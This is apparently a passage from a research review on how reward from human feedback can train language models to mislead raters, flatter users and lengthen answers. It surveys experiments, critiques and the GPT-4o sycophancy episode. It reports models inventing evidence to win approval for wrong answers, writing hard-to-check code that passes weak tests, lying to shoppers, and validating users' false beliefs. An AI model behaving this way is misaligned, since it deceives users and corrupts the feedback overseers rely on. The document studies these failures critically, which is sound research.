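On the reading task, training had not rewarded the model for explaining itself well. Raters found its arguments unconvincing and often chose "I'm not sure", which Wen and colleagues counted as withholding approval. In programming, raters became more confident, and their confidence matched the facts more closely. The false positive rate rose much less than it had under the imperfect rewards.

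Approval rose in the runs where correctness barely changed and hardly changed in the runs where correctness improved, so a developer who looked only at approval would have picked the wrong models. "I'm not sure" may still have been the sensible verdict for raters, because they had three minutes and a correct answer with a poor argument gave them little reason to accept it.

### A reward model that never saw the story

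The most serious challenge to these results comes from Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* While trying to build on the experiments, they inspected the code and found that the reward models for the reading task received the question, the two possible answers and the model's argument, but not the story, so they could not tell real quotations from invented ones. The language model received only the first few hundred tokens of each story. When Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o compare the full and shortened versions, it judged that about 86–88% of the shortened stories did not contain enough information to settle the question. In their rerun, the trained model gave the same letter, always A or always B, for about 98% of questions.

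This is close to the case where a equals f in the formula above. Accuracy added almost nothing to the reward, and the model could seldom be accurate anyway, but it could and did improve its arguments. The appendix run would not have exposed the problem, because its reward came from the answer key, which didn't depend on anyone having read the story.

Chandna and colleagues then gave both models the whole story, switched from Llama 2 to the newer Llama 3.1, and had the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original experiment it had fallen from about 52% to about 50%. This suggests that when a model can find the right answer and the reward model can check it, the model may earn more reward by being correct than by being persuasive.

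Chandna and colleagues also claim that the missing information entirely explains the original effect, but one of their own runs is evidence against this. When they went back to the shortened stories but kept the new model and prompts, accuracy stayed near chance and no longer fell as the reward rose, so the model or the prompts must have mattered too. This run also does not show that the danger had gone. They defined reward hacking as reward rising while accuracy falls, whereas the original study found that human raters' approval rose while accuracy stayed roughly flat. A model stuck near chance could still be learning to argue more convincingly. Only human raters could show whether it was, but Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study, and they reran only one of the three settings.

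The LessWrong version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, includes a reply from Wen and colleagues. They say they withheld the story from the reward model on purpose, to imitate people who have no time to check a long article, and that a flawed reward is different from an instruction to deceive. Chandna and colleagues object that the original paper never mentions this choice and presents the training as standard practice. The comparison with hurried people is also imperfect, because a person with three minutes can at least search the story for a suspicious quotation, which the reward model could not do.

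This criticism doesn't undermine the measurements of human judgment. The raters had the passage, tried to judge the answers, and approved many more wrong ones after the model's training than before. But the reading results now provide little evidence of how often ordinary training would produce such answers. The programming results are more reliable. The experiment's code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code, but Chandna and colleagues would be "somewhat surprised" if this explained most of the effect. They also accept that optimizing for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and say this has already happened in products trained on user feedback.

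### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) found similar patterns in language that misleads without being plainly wrong. It measured empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering, which is using true statements to create a false impression. After RLHF, more than 80% of responses received the top satisfaction rating, a 48% increase, and all four kinds of language became substantially more common in a simulated marketplace. The increases were smaller on political questions, ranging from about 4% for paltering and unverified claims to about 10% for weasel words. Vagueness is a weaker fault than a wrong answer, though, because it is often unclear what a vague political answer should have said instead, while a false claim about a product is clearly wrong.

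Replacing hurried people with AI judges doesn't obviously help. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026), researchers planted errors in answers and had two language models revise the answers with or without feedback from a user. Revisions made without feedback corrected fewer of the planted errors, but AI judges consistently preferred them when the larger model had done the revising. On data from real users, the judges consistently preferred the revisions made without feedback for both models.

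Model evaluators also respond to the amount of reasoning in an argument. In *Challenging the Evaluator* (2025), language models abandoned their own answers more often when a rebuttal gave fuller reasoning, whether or not the reasoning was correct. But fuller reasoning also improved the balance between wrong answers corrected and right answers abandoned. Arguments inform as well as persuade, so a judge who learned to ignore them would make new mistakes.

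*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) gives some reason to hope that persuasive errors don't depend on carefully arranged truths, which checking individual facts would do little to expose. People and language models argued for true or false positions that researchers had assigned them. Those defending falsehoods made more false and misleading statements, while those defending truths appealed more to mathematics and general principles. Only 51 of 3,563 conversations contained a misleading statement without an outright false one. That count is uncertain because judges disagreed more about what was misleading than about any other category. Training may also select different tactics from those people and models choose when told to defend a falsehood. For example, a model could write a tangled program that passes a few easy tests without making any false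 statement that a fact-checker could find.

Developers could look for the tactics directly instead of relying on approval. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) used a language model to check persuasion attempts for 11 strategies, including misrepresentation, false information and impersonating an authority. In a sample of 30 attempts, human reviewers agreed with 95% of the model's verdicts. However, they saw those verdicts before making their own judgments, which tends to produce more agreement than judging from scratch.

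### Foresight and hindsight value

Wen's raters misjudged answers they could in principle have checked while rating. But people often can't tell whether advice was good until later, such as when a television they bought arrives or they file an appeal. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *RLHS* that a rating given straight after a conversation is partly a prediction of what will follow, and that the conversation can distort that prediction.

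They express this with two formulas. Let s be the state of the world, such as which televisions in a shop have 8K resolution. Let z be the customer's state of mind after the conversation, and θ the customer's preferences. EU(s, z; θ) is the utility the customer can expect if the world is in state s, given what someone in that state of mind will go on to do. In slightly simplified notation:

foresight value = average of EU(s, z; θ), with s drawn from b(s | z)

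hindsight value = average of EU(s, z; θ), with s drawn from P(s | w)

The first formula uses the customer's current beliefs about the world, b(s | z). The second uses P(s | w), the predictions a separate model of the world makes from its own information, w. The formulas are otherwise the same, with the same preferences and behaviour. A chatbot can change the customer's beliefs by talking to them.

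Liang and colleagues score a purchase at −1 if the product lacks the feature the customer needs, and at up to 1 if it has the feature, with less for overpaying. Buying nothing scores 0. Suppose a customer needs a television with 8K resolution and the shop has none. A dishonest chatbot says one of the shop's televisions has 8K, and the customer, now 95% sure, buys it. If a suitable purchase is worth 1, the foresight value is 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × (−1), or 0.9. The hindsight value is −1. An honest chatbot says none of the televisions has 8K, so the customer buys nothing and both values are 0. Feedback based on foresight therefore favours the lie by 0.9, while feedback based on hindsight favours the honest answer by 1.

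Their remedy is reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS). After the customer has decided, a language model simulates what happens next, and the evaluator sees that outcome before giving feedback. The simulation does not depend on what the chatbot told the customer, so the chatbot gains nothing by raising false hopes. The simulator needn't be very accurate. Liang and colleagues found that average utility after training was 0.18 with a 70-billion-parameter simulator and 0.12 with the 7-billion-parameter model behind the chatbot, compared with −0.71 under immediate feedback.

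Those figures come from simulated customers. A language model, rather than people, also gave all of the chatbots' training feedback, both immediate and in hindsight. To check whether people would agree with the model, Liang and colleagues had 30 people judge each of ten scenarios, and the majority preferred the same shop as the model every time. Ten scenarios is a small sample, but the match makes it plausible that human feedback would have pushed training in the same direction.

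### Two hundred shoppers

Liang and colleagues then tested the chatbots on 200 people recruited online. Half used a chatbot trained on immediate feedback, and half used one trained with hindsight. Each participant received a requirement, such as "must have 8K resolution", and saw three products whose features were hidden. They could ask the chatbot about the required feature and the prices, and it gave responses generated in advance. They then bought one product or none and rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5. Afterwards, buyers learned whether their product met the requirement. All participants rated their satisfaction again, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product.

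| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating in hindsight | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

The first ratings did not reveal that one chatbot was worse, since they differed by only 0.05 on a scale where individual ratings typically varied by about a point. After buyers learned the outcome, the gap was more than a point, and regret, measured by returns, was almost three times as common with the chatbot trained on immediate feedback. For users of that chatbot, unlike users of the other, the immediate rating had no statistically reliable connection with how well the purchase served them.

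Evaluators with hindsight can correct only the mistakes that the outcome reveals. In one simulated conversation, a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two dishwashers qualified, at $950 and $770. The hindsight-trained chatbot said that only the $950 one met the requirement, and the customer bought it. Learning that the racks adjusted would have given the customer no reason to complain. Liang and colleagues present this as a shortcoming of showing evaluators only part of the outcome.

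### A standard that came with the task

The researchers told participants what to want, so the fall from 3.74 to 2.65 can't show that the second rating uncovered a preference of their own. Someone who had never heard of 8K resolution could take part, follow the instructions, and lower their rating after learning that the television lacked it. The experiment does show that false beliefs led people to approve of advice that failed a requirement they had accepted for the task.

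The formulas couldn't have detected a new preference either. They use the same θ before and after the outcome, so any change in the rating counts as a change in belief. That assumption is safe when the requirement is part of the instructions. In a real shop, learning how a purchase turned out might also change how much a customer cares about resolution, and this experiment doesn't separate that effect from a change in belief.

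Wen and colleagues' experiments have the same structure, except that an answer key and a set of tests replace the product requirement. Few raters can have had a prior preference between two readings of an article about emotion in politics. They had a question with a correct answer and a bonus for finding it. After the model was trained, raters approved more of its wrong answers, which is a miss when measured against correctness.

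This result is narrower than the claim that RLHF misses what people really prefer, but harder to dispute. Even someone who thinks raters construct most of their preferences on the spot can fully accept it, because the task fixed the standard before anyone saw an answer. A request can also set the standard outside the laboratory. A person who asks for an appeal deadline, or for a program that sorts a list, has already said what would count as success. Someone who asks which television to buy has specified much less, and two people who regret the same purchase may regret it for different reasons.

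### Approval for a clear explanation

Raters might value a clear, well-organized explanation for its own sake. If so, they approve of persuasive answers partly because of something they care about, and training that produces more such explanations gives them part of what they want.

This can't account for the results on the programming task, where approval rose as the code became harder to read. It also explains little about the reading task. Raters had to say which answer was correct and earned more for getting it right, so enjoying an argument gave them no reason to choose its conclusion unless the argument also seemed true. The arguments were attractive partly because of evidence the model had invented, which few people would value once they knew it was made up.

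The objection is stronger for the shopping study, where people rated their satisfaction and could reasonably give credit for a polite and orderly conversation. Even when people rated it in hindsight, the chatbot trained on immediate feedback averaged 2.65, well above the minimum of 1. Its politeness and orderliness may explain some of that, though the average also includes people who bought nothing and people whose purchase turned out fine.

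Ordinary reward models are trained on judgments like those in Chatbot Arena, where users pick the better answer by whatever standard they like. A user who votes for a clear but wrong answer may have believed it was right, or may have cared more about clarity than accuracy. To find out which, researchers could tell voters which answer is correct and let them choose again. Those who had been fooled should switch, and those who still picked the wrong answer would be showing that they valued something besides accuracy. Neither Wen and colleagues nor Liang and colleagues ran this test on explanations.

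When both answers are correct, a rater can reasonably prefer the one with the clearer explanation, and learning the facts would give them no reason to switch.

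## Answers that agree with or flatter the user

Suppose someone tells a chatbot that they have 60 days to appeal a tax assessment, when they have 30, and adds that they shouted at the clerk who tried to correct them. If the chatbot confirms the 60 days, anyone can check the rules and see that it is wrong. But nobody can look up whether it should tell them the shouting was understandable, and two people who knew everything that happened could still disagree about whether that reply was kind and fair or excused bad behaviour.

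Both replies may be sycophantic, but only the one about the date can be checked against a fact. Most early research studied cases like that, where a user states a belief and researchers compare the model's reply with both the belief and the truth. *Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) extended the idea to advice about personal matters. It defines social sycophancy as excessive preservation of "face", the sociologist Erving Goffman's term for the self-image a person wants to keep up in front of others. A model can preserve a user's face by comforting them, siding with them in a quarrel, hedging its advice, suggesting reflection when the user needs to act, or accepting a doubtful assumption in their question. One person asked how to become more fearless after several bad falls and near misses on a longboard. GPT-4o offered strategies for rebuilding confidence, while a human adviser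 replied that fear was a good ally.

A model can flatter people by contradicting them. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who writes that they think they did something wrong. A reply that they did nothing wrong rejects their stated belief but tells them what they hoped to hear. Models that are less sycophantic about facts may still be sycophantic when giving personal advice. In *Social Sycophancy*, Gemini 1.5 Flash was the least sycophantic of eight models and GPT-4o was among the most, but in an earlier test of factual agreement, GPT-4o was the less sycophantic of the two.

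When questions have no factual answer, researchers have used other people's judgments as the standard. On 3,027 questions about personal problems, Cheng and colleagues found that models offered emotional validation in 76% of replies, compared with 22% for human advisers, and accepted the user's framing in 90%, compared with 60%. The models' rates are not necessarily too high. The human advisers were mostly Reddit users and advice columnists, who may be sparing with comfort, and the researchers do not treat the human answers as correct.

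A second standard comes from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. In 42% of the cases where the forum had blamed the user, models cleared them. One user left bags of rubbish hanging on a tree in a park because they had found no bins, and GPT-4o commended their intention to clean up. Most people would side with the forum in that case. But the forum's verdicts come from strangers who hear one side, and critics have accused it of being both too lenient and too harsh. When a model disagrees with the forum, it may not be disagreeing with the judgment the user would reach.

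### How agreement gets into preference data

Raters who wrote the prompt may prefer an agreeable answer because they enjoy being agreed with. Raters judging someone else's prompt may prefer it because they share the writer's mistaken belief, or because they are choosing the answer they think the writer wanted, as the InstructGPT contractors had to do.

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) was the first detailed study of sycophancy in real preference data. It used HH-RLHF, a large set of human comparisons that Anthropic had collected. GPT-4 compared 15,000 pairs of responses on 23 features, such as which response was more truthful or less assertive. A statistical model then estimated how much each feature raised a response's chance of being preferred if the others stayed equal. This simple model correctly predicted 71.3% of new choices,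 about as well as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently among the best predictors of approval, though not always the best. Truthfulness also raised approval. No single feature changed a response's probability of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points, so the data gave models modest incentives both to agree with users and to correct them.

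Optimizing for these incentives had mixed effects. As Anthropic trained Claude 2 with reinforcement learning, the model more often praised work that the user liked and repeated the user's mistakes. But when Sharma and colleagues used the same reward model to pick the best of up to 32 answers from another model, the chosen answers repeated users' mistakes less often. Some sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning began, so human approval during reinforcement learning cannot be its only source.

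"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" also tested whether people prefer agreement to truth. For each of 266 common misconceptions, the study paired a message from a user who believed it with two replies, one that agreed and one that corrected the user and explained why. To make the agreeing reply as convincing as possible, the researchers generated 4,096 versions and kept the one a reward model scored highest. Crowd workers usually preferred the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions became harder to recognize. The Claude 2 reward model did the same, and for the hardest misconceptions it chose the agreeing reply 45% of the time. When the correction came without an explanation, the reward model chose the agreeing reply 95% of the time.

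This experiment did not test whether people like being agreed with, although researchers often cite it as evidence that they do. The crowd workers were not the users who held the misconceptions, and they had no internet access or other way to check the replies. When they chose the false reply, they probably found it convincing. These are persuasive errors of the kind Wen and colleagues studied, except that here the false claim was one the user already believed.

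For personal advice, raters' choices seem to depend more on tone than on whether the response goes along with the user on substance. Cheng and colleagues found 1,404 requests for advice in three preference datasets and compared the preferred responses with the rejected ones. The preferred responses contained more emotional validation and indirect language, but they were no more likely to accept the user's framing or to suggest coping instead of acting.

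### Agreement with users who are right

All of these measurements mix warranted and unwarranted agreement. When a user says that Paris is the capital of France, the reply should agree, and a rater who prefers a reply that agrees has not shown a weakness for flattery.

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, distinguished inappropriate agreement from other agreement by having a language model label each claim in a user's message as, for example, valid, invalid, contested or unverifiable, and rate each response on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. On 398 test examples, the model's judgments of whether agreement was inappropriate matched human judgments about 92% of the time.

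They applied this grader to three datasets. In HH-RLHF, crowd workers choose the more helpful response as if they had written the request. In Chatbot Arena, voters judge answers to their own questions. In Community Alignment, a project designed to capture differences in values, annotators from five countries compare four responses at a time. The table gives the percentage of comparisons in which the preferred response was more agreeable than the other, minus the percentage in which it was less agreeable.

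| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Valid, about the user's own actions or work | +15.1 | +11.5 | +3.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

In every dataset, the two responses were most often equally agreeable. Where raters did lean towards agreement, the user was often right. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data weaken the simple explanation that models learn to flatter because people generally prefer agreement. Whether raters push models towards flattery depends on the kind of claim, who is rating and what they have been asked to do.

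The large exception is moral or interpersonal claims that the grader considered invalid. On these, Chatbot Arena voters leaned towards the more agreeable response by 23.4 points, more than for any other type of claim in the table. The voters were judging replies to their own messages, in the area where flattery is hardest to check. But the grader was a language model, and it may have rejected some voters' defensible moral views. The two responses also usually come from different models, so the more agreeable one may have won because it was better written. Unlike the 2023 regression, this comparison doesn't control for other features of the responses.

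Even a weak preference for agreeable answers in the data may matter after training, because optimization would magnify it, as it does a slight preference for longer answers. When two Chatbot Arena responses differed in agreeableness, voters chose the more agreeable one about 59% of the time. With the same penalty weight of 0.1, and two answers that were otherwise equal and equally likely before training, the model would give the more agreeable one 97% of the time. That figure is only an illustration, because real answers differ in many ways at once.

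When most users in the data are right, a reward model may also learn that agreement is good in general, as Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out. It would then reward agreement with users who are wrong, even if no rater had ever preferred it. That would be a reward model error, which new comparisons in which the user is mistaken could correct.

Someone who wants candour when it matters should lean less towards agreement as the stakes rise. In HH-RLHF, the lean towards agreement fell from 12.5 points for low-stakes claims to 2.9 for high-stakes ones, but in Chatbot Arena it rose from 7.8 to 16.3. One explanation is that the role people are given affects what they attend to: a crowd worker asked for the more helpful response may think about consequences, while a person who has just described their own trouble may think about how the reply makes them feel. That would fit the view that raters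 form these preferences while rating. But the datasets also differ in their raters, prompts and responses, and any of these could be responsible.

Training can reward agreement even without human raters. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small Llama model against an AI judge whose instructions emphasized values such as empathy and social harmony. Its rate of inappropriate agreement was about 3 percentage points higher than that of a model trained with instructions that played those values down. They had picked these values because they seemed likely to favour sycophancy, and values picked at random raised inappropriate agreement in some cases and lowered it in others. Placing a profile of the user just before the question had a larger effect, raising inappropriate agreement by an average of 7 points across 14 models without further training.

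### When the rater is the person being flattered

Researchers can find out whether people like being agreed with only if the raters are the ones being agreed with. Cheng and colleagues ran two such experiments on personal conflicts. In the first, 804 people read one of four disputes from the Reddit forum, imagined themselves as the poster, and read an AI reply that either cleared or blamed them. In the second, 800 people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it over eight rounds with a version of GPT-4o instructed to treat their actions as either justified or unjustified.

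In both experiments, people rated the quality of the sycophantic replies 9% higher. They trusted the sycophantic model 6% to 9% more, depending on the experiment and the type of trust, and were 13% more willing to use it again. Those who had discussed their own conflict with it were 25% more convinced they had been right and 10% less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship.

The size of that preference depends heavily on the alternative. The other model in the live experiment was instructed to treat people's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", whatever they had done. Some participants presumably had a good case, and so had good reason to rate that model lower. The 9% is therefore the advantage of a model that took the participant's side over one that condemned them. We can't infer from it how people would have rated an honest adviser, which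 would sometimes have taken their side too.

*Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) used a more even comparison. In the last of its five studies, 500 people described a personal situation and then had a short conversation about it with each of three chatbots, labelled only A, B and C. One affirmed their views, one presented several perspectives without taking sides, and one questioned their reasoning. When asked which they most wanted to keep talking to, 54.6% chose the sycophantic one, compared with the third expected by chance.

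People who chose it were more likely than the others to say that it had understood them best, but no more likely to say that it gave the most useful advice. Those who chose the challenging chatbot more often said that it gave the most objective advice. The majority's choice is therefore hard to dismiss as a simple mistake about quality, since they wanted something other than good advice and knew which chatbot provided it.

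It is less clear whether they had wanted this comfort beforehand. In the first of the five studies, Ibrahim and colleagues asked 228 other people how important various kinds of support would be in a conversation about a personal problem. Those asked about talking to someone close to them rated emotional support and validation 0.77 and 0.64 standard deviations higher than those asked about talking to an AI system. The two groups' ratings of practical advice and new perspectives did not differ detectably. People asked in the abstract did not put much weight on comfort from an AI, but after a few minutes' conversation most people preferred the AI that comforted them.

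The conversation may have created a preference that people did not show when asked in the abstract. Alternatively, people may have always wanted to feel understood but not expected it from a chatbot, so their low ratings of its importance reflected their beliefs about AI. The two studies used different people and asked different questions, so they can't rule out either explanation. But neither study recorded an earlier wish for candour, so it is hard to claim that the majority went against such a wish when they chose the sycophantic chatbot.

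The preference lasts beyond a first conversation. Ibrahim and colleagues also assigned 1,364 people to one of the three chatbots or to a group without one. Those with a chatbot talked to it 12 times over three weeks about possibly unwise things they had done or were considering. Users of the sycophantic chatbot consistently found their conversations more helpful than users of the other two did, and felt better afterwards. They also felt increasingly understood over the three weeks, although the chatbot had no access to earlier conversations.

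They also reported slightly less satisfaction with their social lives than users of the neutral chatbot, 5.51 against 5.70 on a 7-point scale. The researchers attribute part of this difference to the chatbot making users feel almost as well understood as the people around them did. Participants could not have noticed this effect themselves, because it appears only when groups are compared. Their approval of the chatbot over twelve sessions therefore does not show that they would have accepted this effect, and nobody asked them.

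### How much flattery is enough

Few people have used a chatbot like the neutral one in those studies. Language models tend to affirm people without being told to, so Ibrahim and colleagues passed each of the neutral chatbot's replies through a second step that removed validating language.

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, randomly assigned 200 people to discuss three policy questions, such as whether a four-day week should become standard, with one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. One had instructions to put accuracy before agreement, two had instructions to be mildly or strongly sycophantic, and one had no special instructions. The version with no special instructions received the highest average ratings for satisfaction (4.41 out of 5) and trust (4.26), though it was not reliably ahead of the sycophantic versions. The accuracy-first version scored 3.76 for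 satisfaction and 3.73 for trust.

The ordinary version was itself fairly sycophantic, so this result doesn't show that people prefer honesty. On three sets of questions with two possible answers, it took the user's side between 72% and 80% of the time, whereas an impartial model would average 50%. In a separate test in which a user kept pressing for a wrong answer, 60% of its final answers were correct, compared with 82% for the accuracy-first version and 9% for the strongly sycophantic one. Removing flattery lowered approval, but adding more brought no measurable gain, which suggests that ordinary training had already supplied as much as people reward.

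That penalty may come more from the accuracy-first version's manner than from its candour. Participants rated it markedly less respectful than the strongly sycophantic version (3.66 against 4.47), even though it was instructed to remain respectful. Naveed and Fain did not vary tone and agreement separately, so they cannot say which one people were reacting to. Participants also never had to choose between a pleasant answer and a correct one, because the policy questions had no correct answers. Another 198 people used the same four versions for feedback on emails, and the finished emails were about equally good whichever version they used, so frankness brought them no benefit to weigh against its unpleasantness.

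Very strong flattery can lower approval. In *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (Yu and Rau, 2026), about 1,000 people read accounts of conflicts at work or in private life, each followed by an AI response at one of five levels, from critical to effusive. Trust and perceived competence were highest for neutral or mildly supportive responses and fell at the two most flattering levels, most clearly for conflicts at work. Mildly supportive responses also seemed the warmest in most settings, but in personal relationship conflicts perceived warmth rose again at the most flattering level.

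These participants were reading about other people's conflicts, which may make flattery easier to see through. The questionnaire also helped them notice it by asking, alongside ratings of trust, whether the assistant "seemed to be siding with me just to please me" and whether its praise felt exaggerated. Someone who has just considered those questions has a reason for distrust that an ordinary user may never think of. The questions may have brought out a dislike of flattery that participants already had, but it is equally possible that they gave participants the idea on which they then based their ratings.

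Together, the experiments suggest that people like support, dislike being opposed, and gain little from more praise than ordinary chatbots already give. This is less alarming than an unlimited appetite for flattery, but it still poses a risk for training, because approval barely changes across a range of model behavior. If users give about the same ratings to a model that holds its position 60% of the time and one that holds it 9% of the time, training on those ratings will do nothing to keep the model at 60%.

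### Praise that seems to be earned

People's reasons for valuing validation can depend on facts, even though validation itself has no factual standard. For example, being told that you handled a quarrel well is worth more from someone who might have said otherwise. Cheng and colleagues found that participants called the sycophantic model "objective", "fair" or honest about as often as they did the critical one. They were wrong about the sycophantic model, which had instructions to approve of whatever they had done.

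Some of their approval may therefore have rested on a false belief, as it did for the shoppers who thought a television had 8K resolution, and learning the truth might have removed it. Flattery counts as a miss if the person would no longer value the praise once they knew they would have received it anyway. This test doesn't require deciding whether they behaved well.

Cheng and colleagues told participants whether they had been talking to an agreeing or a disagreeing model only after collecting their ratings, and did not ask for new ones. If they had, some people would probably have lowered their ratings, and others might have kept them because the conversation had still been a comfort. Ibrahim and colleagues' results suggest that the second group could be large, since a chatbot that people found easy to talk to was still easy to talk to, even after they learn that it was agreeing with them.

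### Ratings of conversations with Claude

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence from ordinary use rather than experiments, based on 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, from one week in December 2025. Language models classified the conversations so that the researchers did not have to read them. The study looked for the risk that users would form false beliefs, hand moral judgments over to Claude, or hand over actions that ought to express their own values, such as writing to a partner.

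Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe potential for false beliefs, occurred in 0.076% of conversations, about 1 in 1,300. Milder cases were much more common in some areas. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle showed at least a moderate level of one of the three dangers.

The risk of false beliefs usually came from sycophantic validation. Claude seldom invented falsehoods and more often endorsed ones the user brought up. For instance, it told some users that the evidence confirmed their suspicion that relatives or intelligence agencies were watching them. When users let Claude decide what they do, the problem is different and need not involve flattery. For example, someone may ask Claude to write a message to an ex-partner and send it unchanged.

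The ratings come from a separate set of conversations on which users submitted feedback between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues report that users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with a moderate or severe level of any of the three dangers. The thumbs-up rate was below average when users had gone on to take actions they regretted, but it remained high when they had adopted a false belief and appeared to act on it.

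The low ratings are weak evidence that people approve at first and change their minds later, because the group that gave them is partly defined by regret. The classifiers cannot observe a person's values, so they rely on remarks such as "it wasn't me" or "I should have listened to my own intuition" to decide that an action went against those values. People who write that to a chatbot are unlikely to give it a thumbs-up, so a low rating adds little to what the remark already shows. The group excludes users who sent a message that Claude had written and were pleased with the result, as well as those who regretted it but never came back to say so.

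The high ratings after false beliefs follow from the definitions in a similar way. Placing a conversation in that group requires evidence that someone acted on a distorted view of reality, but not that they regretted it. In the December sample, most of these people still believed what Claude had confirmed, so they had learned nothing that would lead them to change their rating.

The averages also compare different conversations. A conversation that ends in regret may have been worse from the start, or the person may already have been distressed and inclined to rate harshly. The data don't show anyone approving of an answer and later disapproving of the same answer. Liang and colleagues collected both judgments from each participant in their shopping experiment, but only about products whose requirements the researchers had set.

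The ratings do establish that user approval is a poor way to detect problems. If people who have come to believe in a non-existent conspiracy keep pressing thumbs-up, a developer who watches only the ratings will not discover the problem, and one who trains on them may make it worse. This is a miss by the standard of factual accuracy, which we can apply without knowing what those users really wanted.

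For actions and moral judgments, *Who's in Charge?* does depend on such a theory. It counts a judgment as distorted if it is "inauthentic" to the person's values, which it describes as guiding principles deeper than preferences about particular cases. The measurement therefore assumes that people already hold the relevant preferences. This is plausible for someone who has always valued plain speaking but sends a manipulative message that a chatbot wrote. It is less plausible for someone who asks whether to leave a partner because they have no idea what to do. Loyalty and self-respect may pull them both ways, and they may have no authentic answer until they reach one. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that a robust desire to defer would also fit the high ratings.

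### The GPT-4o update and the campaign to keep the model

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Within days, users shared examples of the model praising absurd business ideas and applauding a decision to stop taking medication. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

In a post the following week, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, OpenAI explained that it had added a reward based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In a comparison test before the release, the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and decided to rely on the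 users' response.

Users reacted the opposite way when OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 7 August 2025, the day it introduced GPT-5. Many protested, some describing the loss of a friend, and within about a day Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said paying subscribers could have it back. OpenAI retired the model from ChatGPT in February 2026, despite further protests. It said subscribers had asked for more time to move their work to newer models and had preferred GPT-4o's warmth and conversational style, but that only 0.1% of users still chose it on a given day. Most users had no access to it by then, so the figure understates how many might have wanted it.

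The version of GPT-4o that users campaigned for was not the April update, but it was still effusive. In Cheng and colleagues' first experiment, a GPT-4o release from November 2024, five months before the update, gave sycophantic replies that cleared people whom the Reddit forum had blamed.

The prior-preference reading explains the April complaints more easily than the August protests. On this reading, users had wanted honest help all along, and OpenAI had trained on a poor measurement of what they wanted. A single flattering reply could pass for sincere, so users gave it a thumbs-up, but once the model praised everything, they recognized the praise as worthless and said so without prompting from researchers. The August protesters may have long wanted warmth and found it in GPT-4o, in which case its warmth was not a failure for them, even if it annoyed others. Alternatively, they too may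 have been misled and would have disowned their attachment if they had understood it. That may be true of some, but the protests are not evidence for it, and assuming it in advance would mean that no amount of informed enthusiasm for a chatbot could ever count in its favour.

The construction reading can easily explain users' reaction in August. Nobody had a preference for GPT-4o's way of talking before using ChatGPT. Months of daily conversation created one, and by the time OpenAI removed the model, many people held it firmly enough to campaign for it. The preference had become stable in the ordinary sense, since it existed before anyone asked about it and lasted into the following year. But the product helped create it, so it is weak evidence that the training had served something these users wanted at the outset. In April, a reply that seemed kind on its own looked ridiculous next to dozens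 of screenshots of the same enthusiasm for other people's ideas. On this reading, the screenshots gave users something new to consider, and they formed a new judgment.

The construction reading gives no reason to heed one reaction over the other. OpenAI withdrew the update and later restored the model, both times because people complained. If each complaint only reflected what was on users' minds that week, it is unclear why either deserved more weight than the earlier thumbs-up ratings. Critics who applaud the first decision and deplore the second need a standard other than what users said, such as accuracy or users' welfare.

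We also don't know whether anyone changed their mind. The people who shared screenshots in April, the testers who had liked the update, and the subscribers who wanted GPT-4o back in August may have been mostly different people, each with a consistent view.

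## Longer answers

An answer can grow longer without becoming less accurate or more flattering. Someone who asks for the deadline for appealing a tax assessment might get the right date in two sentences, or the same date followed by a list of documents to enclose, the rules on late appeals and advice about keeping copies. If the longer answer earns more reward, either the raters or the reward model could be responsible.

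Raters may prefer longer answers because they want the detail. A person about to appeal needs to know what to enclose, so it is sensible to choose the answer that lists it. Raters may also take length as a sign of quality. If they can't check the rules, they may assume that whoever wrote more knew more, and they can be wrong about this just as they can be wrong to believe a date that is stated confidently. Or the reward model may overgeneralize the link between length and approval, and score the longer answer higher even where raters would pick the shorter one.

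### Detail and padding

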